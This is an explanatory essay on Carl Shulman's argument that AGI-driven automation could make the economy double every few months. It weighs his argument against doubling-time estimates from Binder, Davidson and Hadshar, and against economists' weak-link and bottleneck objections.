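# Carl Shulman on explosive growth and state power after AGI, and the economists who doubt it

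## What Shulman argues and why automation would change growth

Carl Shulman is an independent researcher who has spent about 20 years thinking about what would happen to economies and states if machines could do all human work. He studied philosophy at Toronto and Harvard and law at New York University. In 2024 he set out his views in a long two-part interview with Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The first part, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, covers economic growth, international conflict and the moral status of AI systems. The second covers government, including AI advisers to politicians, the risk of coups once AI is central to the police and army, treaties, and whether AI companies should pause their research.

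Shulman's economic argument assumes that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that can do any work a person can do, including controlling robots, at a competitive cost. He concludes that robots and factories could then build more robots and factories, and that the economy could eventually double every few months, slowing only when it ran into natural limits. If AI could do most jobs but not all, the remaining human work might hold back everything else, which is the main reason economists give for doubting him.

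When Wiblin asked how likely it was that such a transition would clearly begin within 20 years, Shulman said it was more likely than not. That probability covers both the arrival of AGI and its economic effects, so someone could accept all of his economics but give a lower number because they expect AGI much later. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review Shulman recommends in the interview, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even, but by the end of the century. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. Shulman commented on their draft, so the two forecasts are not entirely independent.

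An economy that grows at a yearly rate r doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years. Wiblin puts the growth of world output at about 5% a year, which doubles output in roughly 14 years. At 30% a year, output would double in about 2.6 years. Doubling every three months would multiply output by 16 within a year, which is growth of 1,500%. Shulman's forecast of doubling every few months is therefore far above the threshold for explosive growth, and someone could reject it and still expect growth that most economists rule out.

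### Two channels, and how much intelligence they need

Shulman separates AGI's effect on research from its effect on physical industry. In research, AI systems could do the work of scientists and engineers in far greater numbers than people can, and some of that work would improve AI itself. If each improvement sped up the next, there would be an intelligence explosion. In industry, a country that builds factories faster than it gains workers now ends up with fewer workers per machine, so each extra machine adds less output. Robots controlled by capable AI would remove that limit. Industry could then multiply somewhat like a population of organisms, which would be an industrial explosion.

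Wiblin objected that extra intelligence might bring smaller and smaller gains. A mind with a brain a hundred times the size of ours might still forecast the distant future badly, because events are chaotic. Shulman agreed that this is true of some tasks. An economy a trillion times larger than today's, for example, might extend local weather forecasts by only a week or so. But he said his argument hardly depends on such gains. Japan produces more than Singapore mainly because it has many more people doing similar things, and the same kind of duplication would work with machines. AI at the level of capable people, in very large numbers, would be enough to drive the industrial explosion to its physical ceiling. Such AI would still have some advantages over people. It could work all 8,760 hours of the year, and developers could train one model and copy it, whereas every human worker has to learn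 from the beginning.

Shulman includes greater-than-human ability in his estimate of how productive each AI copy might be. He notes that wages roughly double and then quadruple as people go from some high school to a university degree and then a graduate degree. He finds it plausible that an AI with the equivalent of a million years of education would produce 4 to 16 times as much as a typical graduate-degree holder, though he does not expect it to earn 10,000 times as much. Without that multiplier, the economy would be smaller at any given date but would still grow by the same mechanism.

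Wiblin's objection is stronger against the intelligence explosion, because the explosion's speed depends on how much each gain in ability helps produce the next. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he was unsure how strong this feedback would be at the start, when it would come from software improvements alone. His shortest doubling times also rely on much better robots and solar panels. Many human-level researchers might well invent these, but only if research keeps producing useful results.

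### Growth when investment can build labour

Standard growth theory already contains the industrial mechanism. A common model of the economy is

Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and a is a number between 0 and 1, often about one third. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Doubling capital alone, with a at one third, raises output by only 26%. Meanwhile wear and tear doubles along with the number of machines, so with a constant workforce and constant technology a country eventually spends all its savings on replacing old equipment.

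AGI would turn labour into an accumulable factor, an input that investment can increase. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses the term "artificial labour" for this input: it does tasks as a worker does, but people can own it and build more of it, as they can with a machine. Robots and computers then count as part of the capital stock. Since both inputs can now grow together, output becomes proportional to the total stock, Y = B · K, where B is the yearly output from one unit of capital. If society saves a share s of its output and a share d of its capital wears out each year, the growth rate is

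g = s · B − d

Trammell and Korinek (2023) give an equivalent equation in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory. In their simplest case, the productivity term is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

For example, *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI automation, uses a world saving rate of 27% and depreciation of 6% a year. A rough value for B is 0.48, since US manufacturers in 2022 produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of their physical capital, according to *The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought. With these values, saving adds 13% to the capital stock each year (0.27 × 0.48) and depreciation removes 6%, so capital grows by 7%.

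With a constant human workforce, that 7% of extra capital raises output by only about 2.3% in the first year. Output per dollar of capital keeps falling until it reaches 22 cents, where saving is just enough to replace the capital that wears out and growth stops. With artificial labour, output per dollar stays at 48 cents, so growth stays at 7% and the economy doubles about every ten years.

Seven per cent growth is very fast for a rich country but far from explosive, so removing the labour limit does not by itself produce Shulman's forecast. To grow at 30% with the same saving rate, the economy would need $1.33 of output a year from each dollar of capital. If it still produced 48 cents per dollar of capital but reinvested all of it, it would grow at a continuous rate of 42% and double in about 20 months. The example is crude because human workers helped to produce those 48 cents, and the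 machines that replaced them would require more capital, while better technology and management would raise B. The forecast depends on how much machines can produce relative to their cost and on how much of that output people reinvest. One later estimate, in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, is a doubling time of roughly a year.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, some investment goes to ordinary capital and some to AI workers, and each AI worker costs c dollars in computing hardware and electricity. Using US figures for capital and the workforce, they found that growth exceeds 30% a year if c is no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. Their best guess was that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and they priced that much computing at about $15,000. At that price, saving 20% of output would be enough for 30% growth, and many Western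 countries have saved that much.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions, though. If matching a brain takes 10^16 operations a second, which is also a plausible estimate, c rises to $150,000 and society would have to save its entire output. If capital loses 30% of its value each year, the required saving rate doubles to 40%. The 30% figure seems fairer, since their own calculation gives a chip a working life of three years. They also left out the cost of robot bodies. But they estimate that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so the condition gets easier to meet the later AGI arrives.

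Trammell and Korinek compared automating production alone with automating research alone. Automating production raises growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research is less certain to do so, because new ideas get harder to find. One prominent estimate for the US implies that, in the long run, technology grows only about a third as fast as research effort. If machines do all the research but people still limit production, the stock of research machines can grow only as fast as the growth rates of technology and population added together. With population growing at rate n, technology then grows at g = (g + n)/3, which gives g = n/2, compared with n/3 when people do the research. This growth is faster but not explosive, and it would eventually fade if population stayed constant.

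AI could greatly expand research in the short run. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain. The world has about that many human researchers now, and this computing capacity has been doubling roughly every ten months. That much additional research might help automate production sooner, and the automation would then sustain the growth.

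When both channels operate, they reinforce each other, because more output funds more research and better technology raises output. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth then speeds up over time, as long as doubling all the machines and AI workers would raise output by at least 60% without any new technology. Doubling every input would raise output by 100%, so the condition can hold even if inputs that are hard to expand limit the gain considerably.

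### The physical ceiling on Earth

Some inputs, such as land, are in fixed supply. In one standard version of the model, output grows at the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to the fixed inputs. Labour and land together now take about two thirds of income, so technology that improves by 1% a year supports growth of about 1.5%. Under full automation, the only fixed inputs would be natural resources, whose share of income Trammell and Korinek put below 5%. At 5%, the same progress would support growth of 20% a year. Growth can therefore stay very fast for a long time, though not forever, if fixed inputs take only a small share of income.

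Shulman estimates how far the expansion could go before energy limited it. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17 watts. Capturing 5–10% of that would yield 1–2 × 10^16 watts, or 1.25–2.5 million watts for each of 8 billion people. He rounds this down to a million, several hundred times what people use now. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a body on about 100. At those rates, a million watts per person could power 50,000 brain equivalents of AI, 10,000 human-scale robots, or a mixture of the two. *The industrial explosion* estimates 10^14 robots in total, or 12,500 per person, but it uses the same figures for sunlight and the human body, so the agreement confirms only the arithmetic.

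He also puts a price on this labour. An AI that worked every hour of the year at $100 an hour, a wage that millions of Americans exceed, would earn $876,000. Fifty thousand such AIs for each person on Earth would earn about $44 billion per person a year. Shulman says "more than $50 billion" because he rounds the yearly wage up to nearly a million dollars. The energy figure is so rough that this rounding matters less than the use of today's wages. If skilled mental work became this abundant, its price would collapse, and Shulman himself expects a lawyer's time to become tens of thousands of times cheaper relative to a piece of toast. The $44 billion is therefore a measure of how much work the energy could support, rather than a forecast of income.

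Heat sets the limit because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. To radiate more, the planet must get warmer, so any added heat raises its temperature. Nuclear power could in principle supply far more energy than Shulman's solar panels, but enough reactors would boil the oceans.

Waste heat becomes a problem well before that. Earth absorbs about 70% of incoming sunlight, or 1.4 × 10^17 watts on Shulman's rounded figure. Reactors producing a million watts per person would add about 6% to this. Because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, the planet would have to warm by between 3.5 and 4 °C to shed the extra heat, even before ice and clouds responded. Solar panels would warm the planet less, but Discover Magazine's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero* points out that they absorb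 light the ground would otherwise have reflected. Shulman expects this pressure to push energy-hungry industry, especially computing, off the planet. He estimates that the energy and cooling capacity available in the rest of the solar system is about 2 billion times Earth's.

The figure of 50,000 brain equivalents also assumes that computers will match the brain's energy efficiency, with software that gets as much out of each operation. Shulman thinks this is possible because brains exist, which shows that it is physically possible but not when engineers will achieve it. He considers Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, close to a human brain in raw computing speed, though it has less memory. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. At that efficiency, a million watts per person would run about 1,400 brain equivalents for each person, a small fraction of his estimate but still far more mental labour than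 humanity has today.

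## How quickly an automated economy could double

Shulman uses payback times to estimate how fast an automated economy could double. A machine's payback time is how long it must run to produce enough value, or enough energy, to replace itself. An H100 chip, for example, cost about $30,000 in 2024. A skilled worker paid $100 an hour earns that much in 300 hours, so a chip that did the same work without stopping would earn it in twelve and a half days.

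This assumes that software can get a skilled person's work out of one chip. Like his $44 billion figure, it relies on today's wages, so it mainly shows how profitable the first chips would be. Shulman also told 80,000 Hours that today's chip prices understate the cost of expanding fast, because manufacturers spread the cost of their factories over many years of sales. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. If one year's sales had to pay for all of that plant, prices would need to be about 2.4 times as high. An H100 would then cost around $73,000, which it could earn in a month of non-stop work at $100 an hour. That is still very quick, but the estimate leaves out the companies that build TSMC's machines, which would also have to expand.

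Shulman starts from industrial robots that cost $50,000 to $100,000. He thinks that, with good enough control software, one of them could replace several factory workers, and that further improvements would bring the payback time well under a year. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar test this more strictly in *The industrial explosion*. In their example, a $100,000 robot works three times as many hours as a labourer paid $40,000 a year and is twice as productive per hour. It would produce $240,000 of value a year and cover its price in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the cost of the robot factory. If a manufacturer normally recovers that cost over ten years, but has to recover it in one because robots must double in a year, the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. Allowing for this, Davidson and Hadshar get a doubling time of one to two years, or about a year once AI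 has removed the cost of human engineers and managers.

Solar panels also take time to return the energy used to make them. Studies Shulman cites put this at about two-thirds of a year for thin-film panels in equatorial deserts. If all their output went into making more panels, supply would double in about five and a half months, or more slowly if the panel factories had to multiply too. Shulman's forecast of one month depends on future progress. Solar panels cost about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s and cost about $1 now, and he thinks a further tenfold improvement is well within physical limits. But the earlier improvement took 70 years, and it was a fall in price, which need not match the fall in energy used to make the panels.

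### Organisms, growing firms and chip factories

Shulman's evidence about physical limits comes from biology. Some cyanobacteria double in 12 hours and duckweed doubles in a couple of days, both on sunlight alone. Fruit flies, which have bodies and small brains, can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks. Wiblin objected that larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly. Human populations have grown by about 4% a year at best, doubling in about 18 years, and an economy that makes computer chips may be more like a human than like duckweed.

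Shulman accepted the trend but said that much of it comes from scarce food and slow learning. With unlimited feed, chickens can grow far larger than a wild adult in six weeks. Humans also spend years learning, which copied AIs would not have to do. The point about learning is stronger, since a six-week-old chicken has not yet reproduced. As with the brain's energy efficiency, the biological examples show that fast replication is possible but not how soon engineers could match it.

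Industrial history is a closer comparison. Shulman notes that some companies making complex products have grown by 30% to 50% a year for many years. At those rates a company doubles in 1.7 to 2.6 years, so the precedent supports doubling in a year or two better than doubling in months. A fast-growing company can also hire people trained elsewhere and buy from existing suppliers, which a whole economy can't do. AI would solve the shortage of trained people, since every new factory could have expert engineers from the day it opened, but the suppliers would still have to double too.

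Wiblin also pointed out that chip factories take years to build. Shulman replied that chipmakers expand much more slowly than they physically could because they fear being left with idle plants. TSMC said in 2023 that AI chips brought in 6% of its revenue and that it expected the share to reach the teens within five years. Shulman thought this forecast was too low, and he was right. TSMC told investors in January 2025 that AI accelerators had made up close to a mid-teens percentage of its 2024 revenue, about four years early. This supports his claim that caution holds back investment, but it doesn't show how fast a chip factory can be built when money is no obstacle.

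### Binder's calculation

Payback times for single machines don't show how fast the whole economy could double, because chips need factories, factories need steel, and steel needs mines and power. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, tried to include all of these in a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used US input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other, and assumed no new technology except the AI and robots that replace workers.

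The tables give three quantities for each of 398 industries: the goods it uses up per dollar of output, the equipment and buildings it needs, and how fast these wear out. Suppose an industry uses 50 cents of materials for each dollar of output, spends 10 cents on replacing worn equipment and needs 80 cents' worth of equipment. It has 40 cents left to invest, so it can grow by 50% a year. Binder solves the same problem for all the industries at once:

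x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists the output of every industry, A lists the materials each one uses up, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and B the capital each one needs, while g is the growth rate. He looks for the mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate when all output is reinvested. That rate is called the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

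Binder then adds the costs and delays that a real economy would face. A $30,000 robot that runs nearly all the time replaces about four full-time workers, and $425,000 of data centre replaces about 130. He doubles the capital that mining and fuel extraction need, because ores get poorer as mines use up the best deposits. He also adds delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The table shows how each addition lengthens the doubling time. "Wartime utilisation" means factories work around the clock but stop for maintenance, and "non-stop running" means they never stop. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two.

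| Costs included so far | Doubling time, wartime utilisation | Doubling time, non-stop running |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| Harder mining and fuel extraction | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output consumed | 26 months | 15 months |

The last row uses a standard model in which people weigh consuming now against consuming more later. Because returns on investment would be so high, people in the model reinvest about half of net output. Americans today reinvest far less, consuming about four-fifths of what they produce and spending most of the rest on replacing worn-out capital. Binder expects competition between companies and between countries to keep reinvestment high. If people reinvested only 30% of net output, doubling would take roughly three to four years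 at wartime utilisation.

The US figures do not seem to be a fluke. With free labour and less detailed tables, Binder gets doubling times of 1.8 years for Germany, 1.3 for the United States and 1.0 for France.

Energy is a weaker point in Binder's case. He intends the mining row to cover a move away from fossil fuels, but his separate estimates for clean power show slower doubling. Before accounting for delays and consumption, a nuclear-powered economy at wartime utilisation would double in about 17 months, and one running on solar panels with four-hour batteries in about 18 months, compared with 11 months with today's fuels. Both estimates use costs forecast for 2030, and Binder concedes that four hours of storage is not enough for a solar grid. The switch would also have to come soon, because an economy with four times today's capital would have used up most of the world's recoverable oil.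 *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) puts the doubling time of an economy without fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

In the careful version of Shulman's argument, an automated economy using existing methods and reinvesting heavily would double in about one to two years. That is still explosive growth, since even a doubling time of 26 months corresponds to growth of about 38% a year.

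### Robots in 2026

The calculation assumes robots that can do any physical job, which nobody can build yet. In August 2026, Binder wrote that AI-controlled robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. The Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla was reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. Other full-size humanoids cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, partly because manufacturers make so few. By May 2025, manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoids of all kinds worldwide.

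Price matters much less than whether AI can control the machines well enough. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time in the second row of the table rises only from 11 to 18 months at wartime utilisation.

Binder argues that hardware is already good enough for skilled physical work. Since the late 1940s, people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook. He reasons that if people can do skilled work with such crude tools, an AI that matches the human mind can too. But people used remote arms mainly in places where a worker could not go, so these examples show that the work is possible, not that it would be fast or cheap. Being able to fold laundry also doesn't show that a robot could repair a chip factory.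 A reader who shared Forethought's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

### Starting from today's economy

Binder's doubling times apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output today but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing mix, and construction would rise from 5% to 20%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out the quickest route from today's mix to that one without letting anyone's consumption fall.

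He uses energy output to measure the size of the economy, because every industry needs energy and power plants are slow to multiply. With realistic delays and saving, energy output doubles in four to five years, and the next doubling is faster. If people save half of output and new capital takes six months to start working, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. Saving more than about 70% does not speed up growth, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster. Converting existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, since most of them are homes or already produce things people need.

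A slow start delays growth less than one might expect, because the robot-run part of the economy compounds. In a simplified version of the model, investing 13% of output in it each year doubles the economy in about five years, and investing 0.1% doubles it in about twelve.

In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. He compares this with an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose sharply. The two are roughly consistent, although Epoch AI's figure assumes an aggressive expansion.

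Chip production may be harder to expand. In the discussion under the first part of the series, one reader argued that advanced chipmaking is so complex and has such long lead times that doubling it every year might be impossible at any level of spending. The reader thought it could become the main obstacle after a few doublings, if not at once. Binder replied that chipmaking needs only a small share of the economy's physical capital, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that expanding the industry could make up for long lead times. He admitted that he had not studied the industry in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden within a larger sector.

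This is a real gap in the method. An input-output table records how much chipmakers spend on equipment, but not that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to make in bulk, which might get around the problem if AI could run well enough on them.

### From a year to a month

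Some of the gap between Binder's doubling time of a year and Shulman's of a few months could close without new inventions. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows production methods to change, but only to ones that factories have already used. Firms without human workers need no offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. Removing these shortens the doubling time from about 12 months to between nine and ten, and Binder is more confident of this change than of the others. Firms could also choose cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year.

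Older methods would also help. A steel mill in 1947 used many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel, which is a good trade when robot labour is cheap. With these changes combined, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, before subtracting any consumption. He does not think existing or past methods could go much faster.

Better technology could speed up some industries far more than others. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a solar panel that is little more than a plastic film rolled out on the ground and built to last a year. With batteries and a 1,000 km power line, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. With the factories and their construction time included, energy supply could double in about 16 days. The design relies on a form of perovskite solar cell that manufacturers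 do not yet make at scale.

This supports Shulman's view that energy could multiply within a month, but energy is only one part of the economy. Binder calculates that an economy using today's solar technology would double in about 17 months. Even with free energy, it would take five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Shulman's chip example has the same problem. Binder puts the payback time for computing at about ten days, close to Shulman's figure, but in an economy that takes seven months to double. For the whole economy to double in a month, nearly every important industry would have to improve.

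Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. Concrete must harden, furnace linings must cure, and a new chip factory needs time to raise the share of its chips that work. Binder shows why such delays matter more as growth speeds up. If capital could grow at rate r without delays, and new capital takes L years to come into use, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = r · e^(−g·L)

A six-month delay lengthens a one-year doubling time by less than a third, to about 16 months, but it more than triples a one-month doubling time, to about three and a half months. More productive machines do little to offset the delay, so an economy that doubled every month would need factories that start work within weeks of the first delivery of materials. Shulman expects AI to favour designs that are quick to build, even if they are somewhat less efficient. That would shorten many delays, but Binder's list shows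 that it would not remove all of them.

*The industrial explosion* describes how the speed might change in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of two for more productive workers, three for better-run firms and two for office staff who move to manual jobs. The factor of three looks high. Binder cites US data in which a plant at the 90th percentile produces only about 50% more than an average one from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close about a third of the spread between plants. In the second stage, robot factories double about once a year. In the third, nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things on a very small scale, doubles in days or weeks. The evidence for that speed is again biological, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations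 in about six weeks.

Davidson and Hadshar connect the stages with experience curves, which track how costs fall as an industry produces more. They estimate from past industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. The curves cannot hold indefinitely, since the most optimistic one gives a doubling time of less than a second when extended to the largest number of robots Earth could support. They are more believable over a few doublings, and they show how much growth depends on technical progress.

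A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, which is ten years if each doubling takes a year and ten months if each takes a month. If the economy starts at one doubling a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the increase takes about five and a half years. It takes two years if the doubling time halves after every doubling, and seven and a half years if it halves after every five. The slow build-up from today's economy would add several years to each figure.

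## Why most economists expect slower growth

Binder's doubling times apply to an economy in which machines can do every job. Most economists doubt that machines will be able to do that soon. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 forecasters with a record of accurate predictions how fast the US economy would grow (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year around both 2030 and 2050.

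The respondents also gave forecasts for a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and costs no more than they do. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for annual growth around 2050 under this scenario was 3.5%, a rate that doubles an economy in about 20 years. Their likely range was 1% to 7%, and the AI specialists' median was 5.3%.

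Shulman thinks many objections to his forecast deny its premise. The survey is some evidence against this, because the economists' forecasts stay low even in the rapid scenario, which assumes much of that premise. Karger and colleagues found that respondents disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. But the scenario covers only "most tasks," and in the economists' models the difference between most and all matters enormously. Respondents were also told that regulation or slow adoption might delay the use of AI. When the researchers pooled the forecasts, they capped growth rates at 10%, so the pooled results cannot show how much probability anyone gave to 30% growth.

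*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, lists the economists' reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants and robot factories take years to build, the population is ageing, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Most of these are reasons to expect a delay. The strongest theoretical argument is that automation can achieve only so much while some work still needs people.

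### How a few slow tasks can limit output

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a large set of tasks that all contribute to output. They call the tasks that improve slowly "weak links". How much weak links hold back growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, the scarcest tasks limit total output.

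Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while the output of the others stays the same. If the tasks that do not improve now account for a share s of spending, and the elasticity is e, output can rise at most

(1/s)^(e/(1−e)) times

With s at 5% and e at 0.5, the limit is 20 times today's output. Workers whose jobs disappear could also move to the remaining tasks. If the share of workers doing those tasks rises from 5% to 100%, the output of those tasks rises 20-fold, and the limit becomes 400 times today's output. Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which gives much lower limits. The table shows the yearly growth needed to reach each limit in 10 or 20 years.

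| Elasticity | Displaced workers | Largest rise in output | Growth over 10 years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Do no other work | 3.6-fold | 14% a year | 7% a year |
| 0.3 | Move to remaining tasks | 72-fold | 53% a year | 24% a year |
| 0.5 | Do no other work | 20-fold | 35% a year | 16% a year |
| 0.5 | Move to remaining tasks | 400-fold | 82% a year | 35% a year |

A bottleneck of 5% limits how long explosive growth can last but does not rule it out. Whether growth passes 30% depends largely on how fast automation happens. One of Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments for explosive growth, from 2023, is that widespread automation within a short period could raise output enough to count as explosive, even if the surge was temporary. Once the surge ended, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at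 0.5% a year.

Some economists expect slower growth because bottlenecks would limit the gains from AI. Their best-known examples assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so free and unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Infinite productivity at all cognitive work, which they value at a third of output, would raise output by about 19%.

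The 19% figure assumes that the displaced office workers produce nothing else. If they instead moved into the remaining jobs, did them as well as the people already there, and had as much equipment, labour and capital in those jobs would both double. Total output would then rise to about 2.4 times its present level. That is a much larger effect than 19%, but still far from Shulman's forecast.

The elasticity is uncertain. Studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the value for tasks should be lower, because some of that replacement comes from automating new tasks. They also note that the share of US business income going to computing equipment and software rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3%, although computing became vastly more plentiful. An elasticity below 1 would produce this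 pattern, but the pattern does not show whether the elasticity is 0.3 or 0.5.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulated futures

To estimate how fast automation might proceed, Jones and Tonetti first measured its past pace. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list a hundred or more essential tasks for each industry and judge which ones machines performed in each decade. By this measure, machines performed 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

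If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the country would have missed about 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. These figures are sensitive to the estimated rate of automation. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

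The simulations then add a feedback loop. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. In the first simulation, automation continues as it has in private business. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth stayed at its present rate.

In the second case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, but the model produces it because it has no economic limit on growth once machines can do every task. Jones (2026) presented newer simulations in May, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and summed up the results as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!"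 In those simulations, growth in the second case reaches 13%.

Growth is slow in both simulations mainly because of the assumed pace of automation. At the start of the first simulation, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which would halve the number in about 41 years if the pace stayed the same. In the second, they take over about 4% a year, which would halve it in 17. Automating 95% of the remaining tasks within 20 years would require a rate of about 15% a year, which is faster than any rate in either simulation.

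The slow simulation is also close to a tipping point. Under Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, feedback is strong enough to produce explosive growth eventually if

0.5% + 1.43 × (yearly automation rate) > 3%

This requires an automation rate of about 1.75%, barely above the 1.7% in the slow case. But growth would take a very long time to accelerate at rates near the threshold.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the model leaves out what is new about AI. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks, but companies would have strong reasons to direct research at whatever was holding them back. It does not separate AI research from other research, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up its own improvement. Its parameters also come from decades when AI could do very little. Coey suggests adding digital workers as an input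 that investment can increase, which is the assumption behind Shulman's forecast. He concedes that proposing such changes is much easier than building the models.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) instead argues that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. It therefore predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest simulation.

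### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu uses a simpler method and gets a much lower number. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on each. For instance, if AI affected tasks worth 5% of output and cut their cost by 15%, productivity would rise by 0.75%. Karger and colleagues report his own estimate as about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. He thinks most of the tasks that AI can currently help with have little value, or that AI cannot yet do them reliably.

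Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data and, according to Jones and Tonetti, arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year for the same decade, roughly ten times his figure. Acemoglu's multiplication is also an approximation that works best for small changes, so it cannot describe an economy in which machines do nearly all the work. His low figure therefore follows mainly from his view of what AI will be able to do within ten years, and someone could accept that figure and still agree with Shulman about what AGI would do later.

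### Shulman's replies

The weak-links argument is a modern form of the Baumol effect, in which sectors with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending and so hold back the whole economy. Shulman's first reply is that AGI, as he defines it, leaves no such sector, since machines could do the slow tasks too. Jones and Tonetti's model supports him on this point, since it produces explosive growth when machines can do everything. They cite several earlier models with the same result, including one from 2025 by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. The dispute is about whether, and when, machines will take over the last few per cent of tasks.

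Shulman also told 80,000 Hours that agriculture shrank as a share of the economy while incomes soared. Few products are as essential as food, yet the economy kept growing as farming improved because workers who left farming produced other things. The same movement of workers raises the limit in the table from 20-fold to 400-fold. The comparison with agriculture is less helpful if few people can do the remaining tasks well.

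His third reply is that a sector that starts at 1% of the economy can dominate it only after enormous growth. The amount of growth required depends on the elasticity. At 0.5, a sector whose output never rises goes from 1% to half of all spending once the economy has grown 50-fold. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, it reaches half after the economy has grown only about fivefold. Shulman's reply is therefore strong if people can partly do without the slow sector, and much weaker otherwise.

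### Robot nannies and the demand for people

Some tasks might not be automated because customers want a person to do them. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten class, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, and playing professional sport. Shulman and 80,000 Hours discussed the similar claim that nobody would ever want a robot nanny.

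Shulman thinks parents would change their minds about robot nannies once they saw what the robots could do. A robot nanny could be available day and night, draw on experience with millions of other children, and give expert medical care in an emergency. It would never lose its temper. A human nanny would remain expensive whatever the technology, because if incomes are roughly equal, an hour of someone else's time costs about what you earn in an hour. Shulman doubts that many people would spend all day caring for another family's children to pay for a person to look after their own less well than a robot would.

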